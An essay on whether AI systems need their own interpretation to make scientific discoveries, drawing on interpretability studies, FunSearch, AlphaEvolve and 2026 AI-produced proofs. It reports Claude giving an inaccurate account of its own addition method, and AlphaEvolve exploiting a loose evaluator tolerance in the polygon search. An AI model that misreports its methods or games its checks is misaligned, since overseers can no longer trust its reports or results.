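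The orbit study's result also has a simpler explanation than a failure to find the underlying physics. A planet moves along an ellipse, so a network given enough of an orbit can predict the rest without calculating any force, as Kepler did before Newton. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence that networks do this. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins represented by unrelated tokens, so the network had to learn that neighboring bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions the network received.

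| Past positions visible | Fit of the readout of the ellipse's shape (*R*²) | Fit of the readout of the force (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The force readout is weaker evidence that the network uses force than it looks. Over a short time step, the force is nearly proportional to the next position plus the previous one, minus twice the present one. The direction of the force is therefore easy to read out from a network that receives two of these positions and outputs the third, whether or not the network uses force in its calculation. The strength of the force is not such a simple combination of positions, so reading it out is more convincing evidence, but Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not confirm the result by intervening on the network.

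The network given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favor Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations require no more, which a machine built to discover those equations wouldn't know. They write that even their Newtonian network "'knows' Force, but does not explicitly output Newton's equations". They suggest adding a second network, an "interpreter", to find quantities like force and express them as laws.

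### Describing one method and using another

A language model can describe its own methods incorrectly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of the model's internal features estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

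The model learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and it learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain how they do it. Nothing in this training required its description to match its method. People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. A native English speaker, for example, can put adjectives in the right order and then cite a rule that doesn't exist.

The model may still mean carrying by "carry". Its description is false as an account of its own calculation, but only a meaningful sentence can be false. The description also correctly justifies the sum, as anyone can check. For an AI scientist, the risk is mainly in the methods section of its report. Readers can test a claim about a gene on new data, but if the system reached the claim inside its network, they can't tell from its own account how it did so. Research agents reduce this problem when they do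 their analysis in code, because readers can inspect the code.

### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a model new words and asked it what they meant. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it can read. The researchers added one embedding to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only that embedding. Each training example contained a question followed by "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the symbol, and then an answer. The answers were all of one kind, such as single sentences or flattery.

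After training, the model answered in the right way when the new word appeared in a request. The researchers then asked it for synonyms and descriptions of the word, and tested each one by putting it into a request in place of the new word and measuring whether it had the same effect. The table gives the effects as a percentage of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples.

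| What the word was trained to produce | Starting embedding | Effect of the new word | Effect of a long description | Synonyms the model gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement, declaration, record, text |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | exact, precise, accurate, identical |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique |
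| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | small, tiny, little, mini |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | solitary, lone, isolated, single |

The long descriptions usually worked well. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although no training example contained a description. But a second, stronger model wrote the final descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, and it may have drawn on the style of those answers as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

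The synonyms are much less impressive. Each new embedding began as a copy of an existing word's, and many of the synonyms fit that word better than the new meaning. For example, the embedding that started as "single" and came to mean using "like" often produced the synonyms "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". When asked for synonyms, the model seems to have relied largely on what remained of the starting word.

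Some odd synonyms still had the expected effect. In an earlier trial with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request made Gemini, a different model, much briefer too. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". The word conveys information between machines, but a person could not have predicted its effect. This is a small, real example of the communication Ted Chiang imagined among metahumans, and by Norelli's standard it would not count as an explanation to us.

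A model must also be able to write a new word. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, the model could read the new word but not produce it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that allow a model to output the word, and uses questions about the word's meaning as well as requests for a certain kind of answer. *KoAGE* (2026) tests models on new Korean words that people actually coined. Given the parts, a model formed a word in the same way as Korean speakers in 82% of cases, though it rarely produced the same word. Models had more trouble with new words they already knew. If a model was wrong about how such a word was formed, giving it the correct definition often didn't correct the mistake.

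In all these studies, people chose the concept, and in Hewitt and colleagues' study they also supplied the examples that defined it. That study tested whether the model could produce answers of the right kind. It did not test whether the model could tell if someone else's answer fitted the word, which an interpreter must be able to do.

### From representing something to meaning it

A probe can show that some state in a network tracks horses, and an intervention can show that the network uses that state. To show that the network means horses when it writes "horse", researchers would also have to show that the word activates the state and that the state influences when the network uses the word. Otherwise the word might have no connection with the state, just as the word "carry" had little to do with how Claude added 36 and 59. Wu and colleagues' experiment with photographs comes closest to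 showing such a connection, for familiar nouns.

Researchers also have to decide what the state represents, and the disjunction problem shows that a state can match horses well without representing horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a state represents whatever learning selected it to track. Training rewarded Othello-GPT for predicting legal moves, so its states may represent whatever makes a move legal rather than the whole board. That would fit both the successful interventions and the badly drawn boards.

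Externalists would say that the word "horse" can refer to horses even if the model has no internal state that responds to them. Rhee, who thinks models can have only a derivative kind of reference, regards internal states that respond to particular things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, as indirect evidence that models have this kind.

An agent that lacks such a state may still be able to interpret a word. If it can write a reliable line of Python for "force", as it can for "marks", it can apply the word correctly even if no state in its network tracks forces.

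For a new term such as "factor K", researchers could combine these methods. They would look for a state that tracks the hormone across samples from several hospitals and stays the same when only the freezer changes. Then they would alter that state while the agent examined a new sample. If the state connects the term with the hormone, both the agent's predictions about the twelve genes and its statements about factor K should change. If only the statements changed, the state would affect how the agent uses the term but not its predictions about the tissue.

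## What AI discoveries show about research without explanation

A system might discover something it cannot interpret, as long as someone or something else can check the result. Some AI discoveries happened roughly this way, so they test Norelli's claim more directly than quizzes and artificial worlds do. In each case it matters what checked the result, who explained it to people and whose vocabulary they used.

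### Program search with a fixed evaluator

In 2023 Google DeepMind's system FunSearch set a record in a problem about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of strings of *n* digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to all zeros. Strings are added digit by digit, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. With two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Including 22 would break the rule, because 00 + 11 + 22 gives 00. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. For eight digits, the largest known had 496 strings until FunSearch found one with 512.

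*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. A language model wrote short Python functions that gave each string a priority. The researchers' program then went through the strings in that order, added each one that did not break the rule, and counted the strings it had added. The system put the best functions back into the prompt, and the model wrote new variations on them. The result is easy to check because any two strings determine the one string that would complete a forbidden triple, so a computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs among the 512 strings.

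FunSearch made this discovery without its own interpretation of "cap set". The evaluator determined what counted as a cap set and would have given each function the same score whatever the language model took the term to mean. People explained the results. In a related search, the researchers read one of the best functions and noticed that it treated certain groups of three digits symmetrically, a symmetry the system had used without needing to describe it. They then looked only for solutions with that symmetry and found better ones.

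*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that revises whole programs instead of single functions. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than a method from 1969. Later systems such as Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve work the same way but need fewer attempts.

All of these discoveries depend on the evaluator being right. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians involved, described how they asked it for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. To allow for rounding errors, their first evaluator counted two distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny margin. AlphaEvolve put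 many of the corners in almost the same place, so the evaluator counted different distances as equal. The evaluator applied "equal" as the mathematicians had written it, which was not what they meant. A system with its own interpretation of the problem could have noticed this too, although one built only to raise its score might have submitted the polygon anyway.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

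In the best-known mathematical results of 2026, language models wrote proofs and Lean checked them. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant *c* above zero.

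On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the main factor in the algorithm's running time as 2 raised to a power proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks toward zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every constant *c* > 0.

Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterward. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model produced 14 million tokens (pieces of text) while finding the core algorithm with no human input. Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's public listing has the label "Human understanding: some parts".

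Other people soon made the result easier to follow. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had given up the best bounds to post simpler proofs, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof in 18 pages. In their statement on AI in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quoted by Cook (2026), Mazor and Pass write that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, but that ChatGPT was "invaluable in exploring definitions and proof approaches", so a language model helped to explain the result as well as to discover it.

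Expressing the result required no new vocabulary, because computer scientists had stated the hypothesis in their own terms 27 years earlier. But the bare result leaves out things a reader would want to know. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every assignment when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. It is therefore an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. OpenAI's paper did not give that number, and nobody could have learned it from Lean's acceptance of the theorem.

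### What a proof checker settles

Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that people still had to judge whether the formal statement captures ordinary 3-SAT, and whether its definitions of a machine and of running time match what computer scientists mean by those terms. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended one and found it correct for the weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

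Szeider's check required interpretation. A person read a string of formal symbols and judged that it matched what people had meant by the hypothesis. Such a check would have caught the theorem in kinetic theory that Lean accepted but that turned out to be only about the zero function. Lean cannot make this judgment itself, though a language model could.

Steps that are obvious to people can be very hard to formalize. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives an example from a well-known proof about randomized algorithms. The proof takes a computation that runs in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length) and combines several runs of it using a few simple operations on bits. The combination obviously also runs in polynomial time, and an earlier presentation of the proof on the same blog did not mention this, but formalizing that step in Lean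 is very complicated.

Someone can check every step of a proof and still be unable to explain it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that in 1985, when he was a new graduate student, his advisor Michael Sipser asked him to read Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked everything. Sipser then asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow "had nothing". He really understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. In the meantime, he knew the lemma was true and had better grounds for believing it than most people who could have described the idea.

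A proof checker is useful even to someone who has the intuition behind a theorem. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) mentions that Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, wanted one of his own theorems formalized to convince himself it was correct.

### New concepts and hard-to-read papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that these were under a tenth of the problems the company had given its model. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations of the form *x* − *y* = *b*, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. According to the conjecture, even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT up to a polynomial factor.

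The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), whose blog carries the announcement *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, published her first reactions to the proof. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. The paper centered on a completely new code, which is a rule for rewriting a message as a longer string, here one that can be tested by reading only a few of its symbols. She called the code "some alien craziness". About three weeks later, after studying the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she gave two talks on it. By then she described the code as "Hadamard with a noise test".

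This is the best evidence among these results that an AI introduced a new concept, and the concept turned out to be useful to people. But Moshkovitz describes it in terms that specialists in her field already know. Such a description had to be possible, because Lean accepts a new term only if the proof defines it from earlier ones or assumes it as an axiom, and anyone who looked would see an extra axiom. A theorem that Lean has checked from the usual axioms therefore never depends on a new primitive term, whereas a finding about the magnetic square would. This makes mathematics unusually favorable to fixed interpreters, so a success there is little evidence about "factor K", whose meaning depends on something in a freezer or a bloodstream.

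The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on November 23 led to different views of how new their ideas were. The result concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2, and the permanent is the same sum without the minus sign, 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. For larger tables, the number of additions and multiplications a computer needs to find the determinant grows only polynomially with the table's size. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *VP ≠ VNP* that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent of an *n* × *n* table needs at least about 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3) operations. A polynomial such as *n*ᵏ equals 2 to the power *k* log *n*, so the permanent needs more than *n*ᵏ operations once (log *n*)^(1/3) is large enough compared with *k*.

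Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs seem to use a highly nontrivial kind of compression followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization builds an object that differs from every item on a list. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said that the work went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026). Both can be right, since a proof can use an old method in a way nobody had managed before, but neither researcher's comment identifies a new concept. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no human mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released its 70-page paper and some 73,000 lines of Lean. So it was possible to know that the theorem was true before any mathematician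 outside the company could explain why.

Specialists have found some AI proofs much easier to make sense of. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the OpenAI model's solution to a problem about quantum games starts where his 2016 paper left off and gets past the limits of his strategy. Experts called the method behind an earlier result on distances between points "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest cost. They state that AI generated their main ideas almost entirely, and that they verified those ideas and simplified them for readers.

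In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the advisory group AGMAI asks AI companies not to publish proofs full of "non-standard terminology that renders them virtually incomprehensible". The group drew up its recommendations after collecting over 600 replies from mathematicians. Norelli holds that the language of science must change while remaining understandable, and the language in these proofs fails the second requirement. A model can easily coin a word, but Moshkovitz needed weeks to relate the new code to things her colleagues knew.

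### Whether the mathematical models had their own interpretation

These models differ from FunSearch in more than size. Anthropic describes how a research version of Claude found a new bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are central to the study of prime numbers. On its first attempt, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On its second, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros.

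The system comes close to what Norelli requires. It proposed mathematical claims, wrote the code to compare them with known cases and gave up ideas that failed. If it had misunderstood "zero" or "bound", many of its tests would have been useless. We therefore can't conclude from the mathematics of 2026 that a system with no interpretation of its own could have found these proofs, only that mathematicians can accept a proof without first settling whether the system that wrote it understood anything.

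### Teaching chess without words

Norelli doubted that programs such as AlphaGo and OLIVAW could teach people what they had learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its network's activations for directions that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from inferior lines it had considered, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

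They then kept only the candidates that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the network played better in new positions after training on examples of it. It was new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did.

In the final experiment, four top grandmasters solved puzzles built around the concepts, saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. With four players and no control group, practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. But if the result holds up, the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero even though it cannot produce or interpret sentences.

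The grandmasters learned from examples, which Norelli would not count as explanations because there was no string to interpret. Examples can still do what he wants explanations to do, since the players used them to choose moves in positions they had not seen. But AlphaZero didn't teach anyone by itself. The researchers found the concepts, discarded the ones that would not help and chose the positions. When the players described a plan, they used their own words, and nobody could ask AlphaZero whether the description was correct.

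### Kosmos and the accuracy of interpretations

Outside mathematics and games, there is often no fixed evaluator. Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, receives a dataset and a goal, then spends up to twelve hours reading papers and analyzing the data. Its report links each statement to the code or paper that supports it. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had scientists judge 102 statements from three of these reports.

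| Kind of statement | Number judged | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation, combining several findings | 19 | 57.9% |

A scientist can check a statement about data by repeating the analysis, and a statement about the literature by opening the paper. To check an interpretation, someone has to judge whether a set of correct results supports the conclusion that Kosmos drew from them. Kosmos did worst on statements of this kind. The company also acknowledges that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

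The sample has only nineteen interpretations. Eleven were accurate, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Experts also disagree more about interpretations than about whether a calculation is reproducible, so some of the supposed errors may be differences of opinion. Nobody changed the data to see whether the conclusions would change too, so these figures do not measure evidence-grounded accuracy. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if much of the agent's reliability came from Python, which it could not use when it combined results.

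### Criteria for machine understanding

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between helping people to understand something and understanding it. A machine can help as a "computational microscope", which reveals what people could not otherwise observe, or as a source of surprising ideas that people then develop. To count as an agent of understanding, it must meet two conditions, which draw on the philosopher Henk de Regt's work. It must recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculations and use them in a new context. It must also be able to pass its understanding on to a human expert.

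They also propose a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot detect a difference in quality between their explanations in a range of contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding.

| Result | What checked it | Who explained it to people | In what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets | A program people wrote | Researchers who read the code | Existing ones |
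| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean, with a human check of the statement | Claude in part, then O'Donnell, Kintali, Mazor and Pass | Existing ones |
| Unique Games | Lean | Moshkovitz, with help from GPT-6 Astra | A new phrase made of existing terms |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | A weaker network and the grandmasters' results | Researchers, through selected positions | Mostly none |
| Kosmos's findings | Human experts | Kosmos | Existing ones |

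FunSearch and AlphaZero helped people understand, but neither meets the conditions for an agent. FunSearch never explained the functions it produced, and researchers had to find and select what people learned from AlphaZero.

The models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are harder to classify. One way to test the first condition would be to ask such a model what its algorithm means for the traveling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Fortnow says it gives nothing new, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Someone who understands the algorithm can see this without calculating a running time. A current model might well answer correctly, but it could be recalling the answer to a famous question, so a referee would need to ask less familiar ones.

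As for the second condition, Moshkovitz did learn something from a machine. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for a reasonable version of two central claims, it assembled them from passages throughout the paper. But a different model had found the proof, she brought years of her own work to the conversation, and none of these cases included a referee.

The same standard would disqualify some human authors. The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, remarks in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now requires a video in which an author explains the work, a rough version of the test Krenn and colleagues proposed. AGMAI describes authors' understanding of their own arguments as one of the most important norms of mathematics. But people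 need this norm only because they can fail to follow it. Someone who submits a correct proof without understanding it has broken the norm, but the theorem is still true.

### What remains of the necessity claim

If Norelli's claim is that no machine can find anything new without interpreting its own explanations, FunSearch refutes it. FunSearch needed only a fixed evaluator to find a larger cap set, which anyone could check. A machine also doesn't need its own interpretation to justify a result, since the proof checker Lean can supply the justification.

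Norelli could answer that a result isn't science until people understand it. The Association for Human Mathematics takes a similar position. In its statement on the October release, the association rejects OpenAI's assertion that the manuscripts advance the subject and calls for a science centered on human understanding (AHM, 2026). But it is asking for mathematicians to understand, so one could agree with it completely and still think it makes no difference whether the machine does.

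Mathematicians also seem to have learned something from the unexplained proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, treats research as the attempt to produce new knowledge for a particular society, so what counts as unknown depends on who is supposed to know it. By that definition, the proofs were research as soon as mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem. They could stop looking for a way to compute the permanent with only polynomially many additions and multiplications, though they still had to work for the further knowledge of why no such way exists.

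In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter makes a more practical case for explanation, arguing that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". His own example of metformin shows how little interpretation this may require. Millions of people have taken the drug for diabetes, although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors do need to know that it lowers blood sugar and in whom, which is already an explanation in Norelli's undemanding sense. Carter is right that someone must be able to tell what a finding applies to before anyone can use it, but a doctor, a mathematician or a second AI system can do this.

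More narrowly, an AI agent needs some interpretation of its own to do research with little human direction when nobody could define its terms in advance. FunSearch could do without one because people already knew what a cap set was and wrote it into a program. Nobody could have done that for factor K. The agent that proposed it would have to decide what to measure, write the tests and judge from each result whether the term still applied to anything. A colleague could make those judgments for it, but then it would be what Bisht and colleagues call a co-scientist. The 19 statements from Kosmos suggest that in late 2025 interpretation was the weakest part of a system meant to work with little human direction.
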